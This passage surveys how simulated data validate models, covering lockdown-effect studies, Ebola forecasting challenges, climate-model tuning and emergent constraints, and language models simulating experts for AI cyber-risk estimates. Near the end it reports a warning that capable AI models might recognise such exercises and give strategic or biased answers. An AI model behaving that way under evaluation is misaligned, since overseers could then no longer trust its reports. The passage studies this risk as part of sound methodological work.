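Members of the Imperial team addressed the main objection in a later paper, *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They first estimated *R* without giving the program the start dates of any measures. They let *R* drift from day to day, so it could have fallen before the lockdowns. They then checked how well government measures and mobility accounted for the resulting curves. Lockdown still had the largest effect, whether or not they included mobility.

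This removes the most obvious circularity, but it doesn't show what caused the fall. Fear of the virus, milder measures and lockdowns all began within a few weeks of each other, so a variable that switches on at lockdown can also capture the effects of the other two. Bhatt and colleagues found that the timing of government measures accounted for most changes in mobility, with a correlation of over 85 percent. They describe their attempt to separate the two as a first step and leave a full causal analysis to others.

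The two teams disagreed about which explanation fits better. Mobility alone did much worse than government measures in Bhatt and colleagues' test, but better in Chin and colleagues' test. But Chin and colleagues' mobility model has a weekly random component that can account for any fall in *R* that mobility does not explain, while the original model has nothing similar. The mobility model's better score may come as much from this flexibility as from the mobility data.

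Wood and colleagues refitted the original model to English deaths, replacing the steps in *R* with a smooth curve. In this version, infections were already declining before the first lockdown. A large random survey supports this timing. Researchers asked English people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, and the answers also put the peak in infections before the lockdown. This evidence is more persuasive than another refit because it does not depend on deaths or on any assumption about *R*.

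Across ten European countries, Wood and colleagues found that the turning point coincided with a lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. They conclude that lockdowns were largely unnecessary for reversing waves of infection, but that their curves are consistent with lockdowns having made the waves subside faster. They also warn that fitting a model to data is not enough to validate it.

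A preferred test of an epidemic model is whether it predicts what happens without a lockdown. One Imperial College projection from early 2020 put deaths in Sweden's first wave at about 35,000 under general social distancing without a lockdown. Sweden recorded fewer than 6,000. The scenario was only the closest match to Swedish policy, and that mismatch may explain part of the error, but the modellers could not arrange this comparison in advance.

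By the end of this dispute, few participants doubted that *R* had fallen below 1 or that less contact between people slows the virus. They still disagreed about how much compulsory lockdown had added to earlier measures and voluntary caution. In *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that a lockdown's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. If people are already staying at home, an order to do so may change little.

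Studies with more varied data generally found that stay-at-home orders had a smaller effect. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner et al. used data from 41 countries and found that such orders had a modest effect, smaller than closing schools and universities or limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people. This does not directly contradict the 81 percent, because "lockdown" in the earlier study was a broader package. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* used American data and found that methods without a comparison group tend to overestimate the effects of government measures, because people also change their behaviour voluntarily.

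The original study is therefore good evidence that government measures and changes in behaviour together controlled the first wave, but poor evidence of how much the measures contributed, because its model attributed the whole effect to them. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models, including a version of Flaxman and colleagues', partly by how well they predicted cases and deaths in six countries whose data were not used to fit them. Models that let transmission vary for reasons other than government measures gave more stable estimates and generalised better.

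### Simulated outbreaks with a known answer

Nobody knows the true value of *R* in a real epidemic, so researchers use simulated epidemics to test whether a method can recover it. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, simulated an outbreak in which *R* began at 2.0, dropped abruptly to 0.8 and then rose to 1.15, as if a government had imposed restrictions and later relaxed them. They tested three widely used methods on the simulated infections.

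A method by Cori and colleagues followed even the abrupt changes accurately. A method derived from work by Bettencourt and Ribeiro gave estimates that were too low when *R* was well above 1, because it assumes that people become infectious as soon as they catch the virus. In the simulated disease, people spend an average of four days infected but not yet infectious, then four days infectious. If infections grow at a rate *r* per day, the true value is

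*R* = (1 + 4*r*)² = 1 + 8*r* + 16*r*²

The Bettencourt and Ribeiro formula gives 1 + 8*r*, which leaves out the last term. The error is small when *R* is 1.15, where the formula gives 1.14. It grows with *R*: the formula gives 1.83 when *R* is 2, and only 3 when *R* is 4.

The third method, by Wallinga and Teunis, measures how many people those infected on a given day will eventually infect, which is slightly different from current transmission. People who catch the virus just before a lockdown do most of their infecting after it begins, so this number starts to fall before the lockdown takes effect. An analyst who mistook it for current transmission could conclude that a fully effective lockdown had come too late to matter. The method also underestimates this number for the most recent days, because many of the relevant infections have not happened yet.

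The biases that this test exposed are stronger evidence than the success of Cori and colleagues' method, because Gostic and colleagues gave that method the exact distribution of times between infections that they used to generate the outbreak. This match resembles the inverse crime. Gostic and colleagues warn that such ideal tests overstate accuracy with real data, and they also test the effects of wrong distributions, missing cases and reporting delays.

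One of their warnings applies directly to the lockdown dispute. Analysts often estimate when people caught the virus by subtracting a randomly drawn delay from each recorded date, which can bias the result. Wood and colleagues report that at least one group advising British policymakers used this approach with deaths. It fails because, early in an epidemic, most of the people who have already died had unusually short illnesses. Analysts can catch the mistake by simulating deaths from the estimated infections and checking whether they resemble the recorded ones.

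### Forecasting an outbreak that someone else wrote

Gostic and colleagues knew the answer when they ran their tests, whereas in a blind challenge one team builds the synthetic environment and others are scored on it without knowing how it works. The Ebola Forecasting Challenge, organised under an American research programme called RAPIDD, worked this way. According to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, the organisers set it up in June 2015. The West African epidemic had ended in most places by then, so they used simulated data designed to mimic it.

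The generator was a detailed model of Liberia that simulated individual people. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* describes the four outbreaks the model produced, which differed in data quality and quantity, people's behaviour, and the measures against the disease. Interventions brought three of them under control. In the fourth, cases declined temporarily but the outbreak remained uncontrolled, so a forecaster who extended the latest trend would have predicted its end too early.

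Organisers can vary the data quality in a simulation to study how it affects forecasts. When a forecast of a real epidemic fails, the method may be bad or the case counts may be wrong, and nobody has the true counts. In a simulation, the organisers have both the true infections and the degraded reports they gave the forecasters. To isolate the effect of data quality, however, they would need to release good and bad reports of the same outbreak. If data quality and the course of the epidemic both change between scenarios, either could cause a worse score.

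Blinding prevents the forecasters from adjusting the outbreak until their method succeeds, or adjusting the method until it suits the outbreak. It therefore greatly lowers the fixed-outcome probability for claims about which method forecasts such outbreaks best. The probability stays above zero because the organisers and the forecasters may have learned the same assumptions from the same textbooks. If they all believed that safe burials quickly stop Ebola, for example, a forecast based on that belief would do well whether or not the belief was true.

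A blind challenge also doesn't show whether the generator resembles any real epidemic. A method may win because it handles irregular data well, which would help in a real outbreak, or because it suits the simulated pattern of contacts between Liberians, which might not help. Four outbreaks are also a small sample. If two methods are equally good, each has a 1 in 16 chance of beating the other in all four. Scoring the methods every week adds many scores but few independent ones, because a method that forecasts an outbreak badly one week will probably do so again the next.

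An outbreak can serve as a blind test only until the organisers release its outcome. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology* later used the same four outbreaks to test its own forecasting methods. Such reuse makes comparisons easier, but researchers who know the outcomes can choose among methods with them in mind. A challenge for AI risk models would therefore need new scenarios for each round.

### Forecasts of real epidemics

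Forecast hubs run blind tests on real diseases. Many teams submit forecasts in a common format before the outcome is known, and the organisers compare them with the cases, hospital admissions or deaths that health authorities later report. Nobody can drop a bad forecast after seeing the result, and the data come from a real epidemic rather than a simulation written by one of the teams.

Teams usually submit ranges as well as single numbers, and interval coverage is the share of those ranges that contain the outcome. If a team's 95 percent intervals are right, about 95 of every 100 should contain it. If the forecasts were also independent, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that fewer than 90 did. Real forecasts are not independent, because one unexpected wave can push outcomes outside a team's intervals for dozens of regions in the same week. Evaluators also need to measure the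 width of the intervals, because a team that always forecasts between zero and ten million cases will achieve perfect coverage without providing useful information.

Hubs have also made it possible to test methods that learn from synthetic data. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a program that searches a library of simulated outbreaks for those most similar to the current one. Using only the data available on each forecast date, it was competitive with models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) tested machine-learning models trained only on data available before 2020. Models trained on synthetic outbreaks alone forecast COVID-19 cases better than models trained on real records of other diseases, and those trained on both did best.

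These studies trained the method on simulated outbreaks and tested it on real cases. The simulations did not have to be accurate in detail, as long as they were varied enough to include something like the real epidemic. Good results on real cases are much stronger evidence than good results on more simulated outbreaks would be. Hindsight could still have helped, because the researchers designed their simulations after the pandemic and knew that it had come in repeated waves. Submitting forecasts to a hub during the next epidemic would rule this out.

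Even an excellent record in a hub supports only the kind of claim the hub tests. Flaxman and colleagues checked their model's forecasts against 14 days of deaths they had not used to fit it. Such a check can help a health service plan its beds, but it cannot show why *R* fell, because rival explanations can give the same forecast.

### Comparing only what is not shared

Many simulations use real data as inputs and are then compared with real data, sometimes from the same source. Vivarium's *Fuzzy checking*, part of the documentation for a program that simulates population health, gives a rule for this situation. When modellers decide how far a simulated value may differ from a real one, they should count only uncertainty from the parts of the data that the simulation did not use as inputs.

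Suppose a survey finds that 20 percent of adults have high blood pressure, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the modellers did not use the survey to build their simulation, a simulated value of 22 percent is no cause for concern, because the survey could easily be wrong by that much. But if they took the rate for each age group from the survey, the simulation inherits the survey's errors, so those errors cannot explain a difference between the two. Only a different mix of ages could legitimately explain one, and it might account for half a point. A value of 22 percent would then point to a fault in the program or in its population.

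Vivarium uses the rule to decide when to investigate a mismatch, but the rule also indicates how much evidence a match provides. If the survey was never an input, matching its figure of 20 percent is some evidence that the simulation is right about blood pressure, but if the survey supplied the rates, the same match shows mainly that the program combined the age groups correctly. If the survey missed people who avoid doctors, the true figure could be 30 percent and the simulation would still match the survey.

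In the hospital example, a team that took its attack rates from an incident database would need a different source to test the predicted thefts. Records that another organisation collected by a different method would be best, because they might include incidents missing from the database.

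## Climate models

Epidemic forecasts can be checked within weeks, but most of today's climate modellers will not live to compare their projections for 2100 with the real climate. Climate scientists therefore also compare models with the past climate, treat one model's output as if it were the real world, simulate measuring instruments before anyone builds them, and check earlier modellers' predictions against what has happened since.

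A climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters they adjust. Scientists often compare models by their equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

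### Tuning to a known record

Aerosols, which are small particles in the air, cool the climate overall, but nobody knows exactly how much. Modellers therefore often choose the strength of this effect that makes their model best fit the temperature record. If they then cite the fit as support for the model, they are double-counting the temperature data.

IPCC (2007), an assessment by the UN's climate panel, accepts tuning if modellers keep each parameter within the limits that observations allow and have fewer parameters to adjust than observations to match. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote a stricter rule from a later IPCC report, that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation". Their earlier paper, *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), argues that Bayes' rule supports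 no such ban, because tuning is a form of hypothesis testing in which data raise the probability of some parameter values and lower that of others. The same calculation can also favour one type of model over another.

In *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, Werndl illustrates this with two types of model, a straight line *y* = *mt* and a curve *y* = *nt*². Suppose the data are *y* = 5, 11 and 14 at times *t* = 1, 2 and 3. Before seeing them, a researcher thinks *m* is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, and *n* equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, the probability of the data given each value of *m* or *n* is proportional to e^(−*S*/8), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the data and the model's predictions.

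| Version | *S* | Relative probability of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4*t* | 14 | 0.174 |
| 5*t* | 2 | 0.779 |
| 6*t* | 18 | 0.105 |
| *t*² | 90 | 0.00001 |
| 2*t*² | 34 | 0.014 |
| 3*t*² | 174 | practically 0 |

The data tune the line, since *m* = 5 now has about three-quarters of the probability among the straight lines. They also multiply the odds on a straight line over a curve by 74, because the average likelihood is 0.353 for the three versions of the line and 0.0048 for those of the curve. The researcher has correctly used all three points both to tune the line and to compare it with the curve.

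This works because the curve could not fit the data with any of its allowed values. By contrast, the equation *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² passes exactly through any three points if its coefficients can take any value, so fitting them perfectly is no reason to believe it. Werndl makes the same point about an equation with 100 adjustable parameters and 100 data points. A tuned fit is therefore evidence for a model only to the extent that the tuning could have failed.

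In a 2002 study that Steele and Werndl describe, L. D. Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones. They tried a range of aerosol strengths and climate sensitivities in both. Every version that fitted the temperature record about as well as the best one included natural influences, so the models with only human influences failed the test. The same record also narrowed down the aerosol effect.

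Data can also favour one model over another because the model fits them with more plausible parameter values. Suppose physicists' estimates of the aerosol effect follow a normal distribution, with a mean of −1 watt per square metre and a standard deviation of 1. One model fits the record only if the effect is between −1.5 and 0.2, and another fits equally well but only if the effect is between −2.7 and −1. Under the physicists' distribution, these ranges have probabilities of 58 and 46 percent. If the models are otherwise alike, the record favours the first by about 1.3 to 1.

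### Why a successful prediction can count for more

Steele and Werndl object to counting the same evidence twice. A detective who suspects a rich guest because of an expensive earring at the murder scene cannot strengthen the case by citing the earring again. The same problem can arise in climate modelling, because modellers know how much the world warmed in the 20th century and are unlikely to keep a design that gets this badly wrong.

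How closely they tune to that warming is disputed. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, points out that one generation of models produced between 0.25 and 1.17 °C of warming over the century, a range too wide for precise tuning. However, a review quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Six Tuning and Seasonal Contrasts* (2017) notes that some modelling groups tune to it, explicitly or implicitly, while others may not. Readers often cannot tell whether a model that fits the warming well was tuned to it.

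Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that successful predictions can reveal good features of a model that are otherwise hard to detect. Suppose half of all published models are sound and half are makeshift. Modellers adjust both kinds to match the past, and 95 percent of the sound models and 90 percent of the makeshift ones do. But 80 percent of the sound models and only 30 percent of the makeshift ones correctly predict the next twenty years. Matching the past then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50 to 51 percent, while a correct prediction raises it from 50 to 73 percent.

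This argument also uses Bayes' rule, so it is compatible with the case of the line and the curve. There, the researcher could see every version of both models and how well each fitted. Readers of a paper on a climate model or an AI risk model usually see only the final version, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence for them. Steele and Werndl themselves accept in *Model-Selection Theory* (2018) that sometimes only data not used for calibration can confirm a model.

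Cross-validation is a compromise between the two positions. Researchers leave out one data point, tune the model to the rest, predict the missing point and repeat this for every point. This uses each point for both tuning and testing, but never in the same round. With the three points above, the line misses by 0, 1 and 1, and the curve misses by 3, 3 and 13.

None of these methods helps if the future follows different rules from the past. Suppose *y* equals 5*t* up to time 3 and then stays at 15. Data from the first three periods fit this rule and the straight line equally well, so they cannot favour either. Steele and Werndl report that some climate scientists worry about this in the case of a warmer world that nobody has yet observed. There may also be a better model that nobody has thought of. Researchers can still compare the models they have, but they cannot calculate how strongly the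 data support any of them against every possible alternative.

### Treating one model as the real world

A perfect-model test lets researchers check climate predictions without waiting for the future. They choose one climate model and treat its output as the real world. They use its simulated past as their observations, predict its simulated future with the other models, and check the prediction against that simulated future. Then they repeat this with each model in turn as the real world.

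Suppose four models give the following warming:

| Model | Past warming (°C) | Future warming (°C) | Prediction from the other three (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

To predict future warming in model A, the researchers average the ratio of future to past warming in models B, C and D. The average is 3.04, and multiplying it by A's past warming of 0.6 °C gives 1.8 °C. The method's predictions are never off by more than 0.2 °C. If the real world has warmed by 1 °C, the prediction from all four models together is another 3 °C.

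Suppose all four models leave out the carbon that thawing soil releases, and that this carbon will add 0.5 °C of warming. The real warming will be 3.5 °C, and the prediction will miss it by more than twice the largest error in the test. The test could not have revealed this error, because the model that stood in for the real world always left out the same process. Adding a fifth model with the same omission would not reveal it.

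The test is still useful for rejecting methods. If a method cannot predict the future of a simulated climate from a set of similar models, researchers have little reason to trust it with the real one. They can also count how often a method's 90 percent intervals contain the simulated outcome, a check that would take centuries with the real climate. A good result shows that the method would work if the real climate differed from the models no more than the models differ from one another.

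### Models with common ancestors

Climate models with different names are often similar, because modelling centres publish several versions of a model and borrow code from each other. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) lists 42 models from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Fourteen of them have a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, compared with 2 of the 28 models listed from the previous round, CMIP5.

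The fourteen models belong to at most seven families, so they don't amount to fourteen separate warnings. Four are versions of the American model CESM2, four use the atmosphere model of the British Met Office, and two come from the same French centre. If the Met Office's treatment of clouds exaggerates warming, all four models that use it could have the same fault.

A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

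*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 42 models and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 8 models. At 0.2 it is between 4 and 5, and at 0.5 it is 2. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models join the project. Nobody can measure ρ for warming in 2100, because the errors will be unknown until then.

Models with shared ancestry don't always agree. The Norwegian model NorESM2 is based on CESM2, but its sensitivity is about 2.5 °C, compared with 5.2 °C for CESM2. Counting families instead of models is therefore only a rough correction. The correction matters particularly in a perfect-model test, where researchers should withhold the whole family. If they withhold CESM2 but keep a sister version with a sensitivity of 5.1 °C, the models used to make the prediction still include a near copy of the one being predicted.

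### Emergent constraints

Schlund and colleagues recount that a 1979 report put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and that the IPCC gave the same range more than thirty years later. An emergent constraint is an attempt to narrow this range by combining models with observations. Researchers look for something measurable in today's climate that varies between models in step with their sensitivity, such as how cloud cover changes with sea temperature. They fit a line to the models' results, measure the same thing in the real world and read the corresponding sensitivity off the line.

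With dozens of models and thousands of measurable quantities, some correlations will arise by chance. Schlund and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Peter Caldwell and others, which examined 19 published constraints and found only 4 credible. The review also tested five older constraints on newer models, and only one passed.

Schlund and colleagues then ran a larger test of this kind when CMIP6 arrived. They applied 11 constraints that predated the release of the new models to both rounds. The table shows how much of the variation in sensitivity between models the measurement accounts for in six of the constraints.

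| Measurement | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 41% | 16% |
| Response of cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% |
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 31% | 1% |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

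Eight of the 11 relationships were statistically significant in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. The resulting ranges for climate sensitivity were 51 percent wider on average in CMIP6, at about ±1.1 °C compared with ±0.7 °C. Five is still far more than chance would produce, since 11 spurious relationships would yield about one significant result in every two such studies. But these calculations treat the models as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

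The evidence is strongest for the constraint that compares cloud cover in the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. Evgeny Volodin proposed it in 2008 using models older than both rounds in the table, so both rounds were new data, and it was significant in both. The last row shows why a constraint should not be judged on a single set of models. The constraint on low ocean clouds accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the CMIP5 models that its inventors had used. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from the same round, the figure fell to 5 percent, and in CMIP6 it rose to 62 percent.

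The failures may be due to chance, or the older models may have been too much alike. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, show that strong relationships can arise when models share simple assumptions. Suppose every model describes clouds with a single adjustable number, which controls both their seasonal changes and their response to long-term warming. The models will then fall on a line, even if seasonal changes and long-term response are unrelated in real clouds. If newer models add a second number that affects only the long-term response, they will scatter around the line. A perfect-model test among the older models would not expose the problem, because the withheld model would fall on the same line.

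The constraint from temperature variability had seemed better founded than most because it rests on a general physical theory linking a system's natural fluctuations to its response to a disturbance. Its failure in CMIP6 led some of its original proposers to examine its assumptions in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024). *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) argues that variability still carries information if researchers combine it with the models' response to added carbon dioxide. This may be right, but the argument draws on the CMIP6 models themselves, so a later round of models would be a better test.

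Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, write that emergent constraints remain heavily debated, but that nothing can really replace relating projections to things people can already observe. If AI risk modellers find that a short test predicts failures across a dozen current AI models, they have the same kind of relationship. They could publish it and then check whether it holds for the next generation of models.

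### Twin experiments

Weather agencies use simulations to decide which instruments to buy. A new satellite is expensive, and an agency wants to know before the launch how much it would improve forecasts. In a twin experiment, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run a weather model for several months and treat the result as the true weather.
2. Calculate what existing instruments and the new satellite would have measured in this weather, and add realistic errors.
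3. Give these measurements to a forecasting system that does not have access to the true weather.
4. Compare its forecasts with the true weather, with and without the satellite.

An "identical twin" experiment, weather forecasting's version of the inverse crime, tests a forecasting system on simulated weather produced by the system's own model. Real forecasts go wrong because forecasters don't know the atmosphere's exact starting state and because their model is imperfect. An identical twin experiment has only the first problem, so better measurements appear to help more than they would in reality.

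Suppose forecasts start with a typical error of 1 °C, which doubles by the third day. The satellite would halve the starting error. If the model adds an independent error of its own, the total on the third day is

√((2 × starting error)² + (model error)²)

In an identical-twin experiment, the model error is zero, and the satellite cuts the total error from 2 to 1 °C, or by 50 percent. If the model error is 2 °C, the satellite cuts the total error from 2.83 to 2.24 °C, or by only 21 percent.

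Researchers can reduce this bias by making forecasts with a different model from the one that produced the weather simulated as the truth. But two weather models may share code or assumptions, as climate models do, and then they will differ less from each other than from the atmosphere. To check whether the models differ enough, researchers leave an existing instrument's data out of real forecasts and measure how much worse the forecasts become. Then they do the same in the simulation and compare the two effects.

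In the example, suppose that removing an existing instrument raises the starting error from 1 to 1.2 °C:

| Model error in the simulation | Increase in forecast error without the existing instrument | Reduction in forecast error with the new satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C (identical twin) | 20% | 50% |
| 1 °C | 16% | 37% |
| 2 °C | 10% | 21% |

If real forecasts become 10 percent worse without the existing instrument, only the last row matches reality, and the agency should expect the satellite to improve forecasts by about 21 percent. This measurement rules out the other two simulations, which were too favourable. The satellite itself remains untested, however, and the estimate could be wrong if the satellite measures something quite different from the existing instrument, such as wind instead of temperature. Developers of AI safeguards could similarly check whether a simulation reproduces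 the measured effect of a safeguard already in use before relying on it to assess a new one.

### Old forecasts that have come due

Climate modellers have published projections since the early 1970s, so the older ones can now be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections with measured temperatures from the year each was published up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. It counts a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two includes zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little.

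A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because its authors wrongly guessed future emissions. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given change in forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

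where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.2 °C per decade while the forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre, the implied response is 1.85 °C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. Correcting for that difference (1.54 / 1.27) reduces the overestimate to roughly 21 percent, which is within the margin of error.

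The correction in this study did not always favor the models, although a correction made after the outcome is known can look like an excuse. It made five projections consistent with observations, but it made one from 1970 by J. Murray Mitchell inconsistent. Mitchell's temperature forecast had been among the most accurate because two errors offset each other. Like several models of the time, his ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, which made its response too strong, and it left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak.

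The correction did not improve the projections' average skill score, which was 0.69 both before and after. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection this score, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming that temperatures will not change. Some of the 14 projections are consistent with observations partly because their margins of error are wide. Three of the 17 projections come from Hansen's 1988 paper, and all 17 concern the same warming, so they are not separate successes.

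Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the past. The modellers had already published their projections and could not adjust their models afterwards. The earliest projections were also risky, because many people in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. RealClimate (2019) concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is reasonable for the link between greenhouse gases and average global temperature, which is all the study tested. The results give much less support to projections of regional rainfall.

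The study ends with 2017, before 2023 and 2024 set new temperature records. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) used data up to 2024 to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year for about 70 years. Their estimate relies on the fact that models that warm more after 1975 tend to have a higher response. The British model UKESM1, for example, warmed by 1.44 °C between 1975 and 2024 and has a response of 2.79 °C, while a Russian model warmed by 0.70 °C and has a response of 1.33 °C.

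Boardman and colleagues' estimate is 1.81 °C, with a 90 percent range from 1.28 to 2.33 °C. The record years raised it only slightly from estimates based on data up to 2019. The projections that fit the observed warming lie in the low to middle part of the CMIP6 range, so the most sensitive of the new models probably exaggerate future warming. Schlund and colleagues note that an earlier constraint based on recent warming gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6, unlike most cloud-based constraints. However, this constraint can mislead when a group tunes its model to recent warming, because the model can combine a high sensitivity with strong cooling from aerosols and match the record without having a realistic response.

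## From simulated experts and sandboxes to deployed AI systems

AI risk modellers often lack the kind of measurements that climate modellers can use, so they have to ask experts instead. Because such experts are scarce, some modellers now ask AI systems to simulate them. Modellers also rely on sandboxes to learn how AI systems behave, although a system may act differently in real use. Both practices depend on external validity, which is how well a result from a test setting holds outside it.

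### People and AI systems as experts

Murray and colleagues ask human experts and a language model the same kind of question: if a given benchmark task is the hardest that an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group using that system to succeed at a given step of an attack? The experts first answer alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised estimates.

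In the simulated version, a language model plays five invented cybersecurity specialists. For each one, it analyses the benchmark task, sets a plausible range, criticises its first estimate and gives a final one. The researchers average the five results.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on simulated experts.

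### Three false estimates among twelve

Before estimating what AI adds to a risk, the team estimates the risk without AI and has a specialist review the numbers. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and the written reasons for them.

| Step of the attack | Original | Altered | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
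| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

All three objections were in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review works as planned, at least for cyber risk. However, they had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and had made large changes, of 20 to 65 percentage points. A reviewer who catches only 37 percent of such errors would still catch all three 5 percent of the time. The published log includes only his comments on the altered steps, so readers cannot tell how many of the unaltered estimates he also thought were too high.

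The test also provides little evidence about whether the original estimates were right. The reviewer compared the numbers with his own beliefs, so if he and the team had learned from the same industry reports, he would have approved any error those reports contain. The team warns in its notes that the source material for all three steps is weak.

### How closely simulated experts match people

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, so these gaps compound. Halving all three cuts the total to one eighth. In some cases, the human estimates implied an increase in total risk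 more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

Barrett and colleagues also found that current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage in two scenarios. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Another was that they gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. For quantities, the method calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

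Suppose the most likely number of attacks is 10, with a range from 5 to 100. The mean is 24.2. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but gives a range from 5 to 20, the mean falls by more than half, to 10.8.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the other agents' results. For two leading models, the predictions had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.98 with the true scores across three benchmarks, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

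Most of this success depended on the agents' names. On two of the benchmarks, hiding the names of the agents and the benchmark made the correlation negative. The panels' estimates evidently reflected which AI models were generally stronger, and a ranking by general capability might have done nearly as well. That information helps little in estimating how many criminals will attempt an attack. The panels were also overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

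Comparisons with people are harder to interpret because people disagree. When two human panels estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware, their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The panel simulated by GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5 points, so it must have disagreed with the other. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave estimates about half the human experts' median.

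Lorenz and Fritz found the cause of one disagreement. The simulated experts had estimated the average ransom over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing, instead of the average among victims who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. The correction is sensible, but they made it after seeing the human answers, so the improved match is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been.

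### Epistemic circularity

Jackson and colleagues warn of "epistemic circularity" when AI systems help estimate AI risk, because these tools have the same basic design as the systems they assess. They add that more capable models might also recognise such an exercise and give biased or strategic answers. They call for outside validation and human oversight, but do not propose excluding simulated experts, since there are so few human ones.

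The problem also has a more ordinary form that involves no strategy. A language model is trained on the reports and forum posts that human specialists read and write, so agreement between the model and the specialists may be one opinion counted twice. The same applies to simulated social media users when the model behind them was trained on research about echo chambers. Giving one model five expert profiles hardly helps, because the result is much closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz found that after one round of feedback, different profiles on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.4.

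The same error can also enter an estimate twice. In the cyberattack study, a language model helped rank one benchmark's tasks by difficulty, and a language model then estimated the danger of a system that could solve each task. If both are wrong about what a task demands, both the ranking and the risk estimate will be wrong. The team had a human specialist check part of the ranking, and outside evidence of this kind can expose such shared errors.

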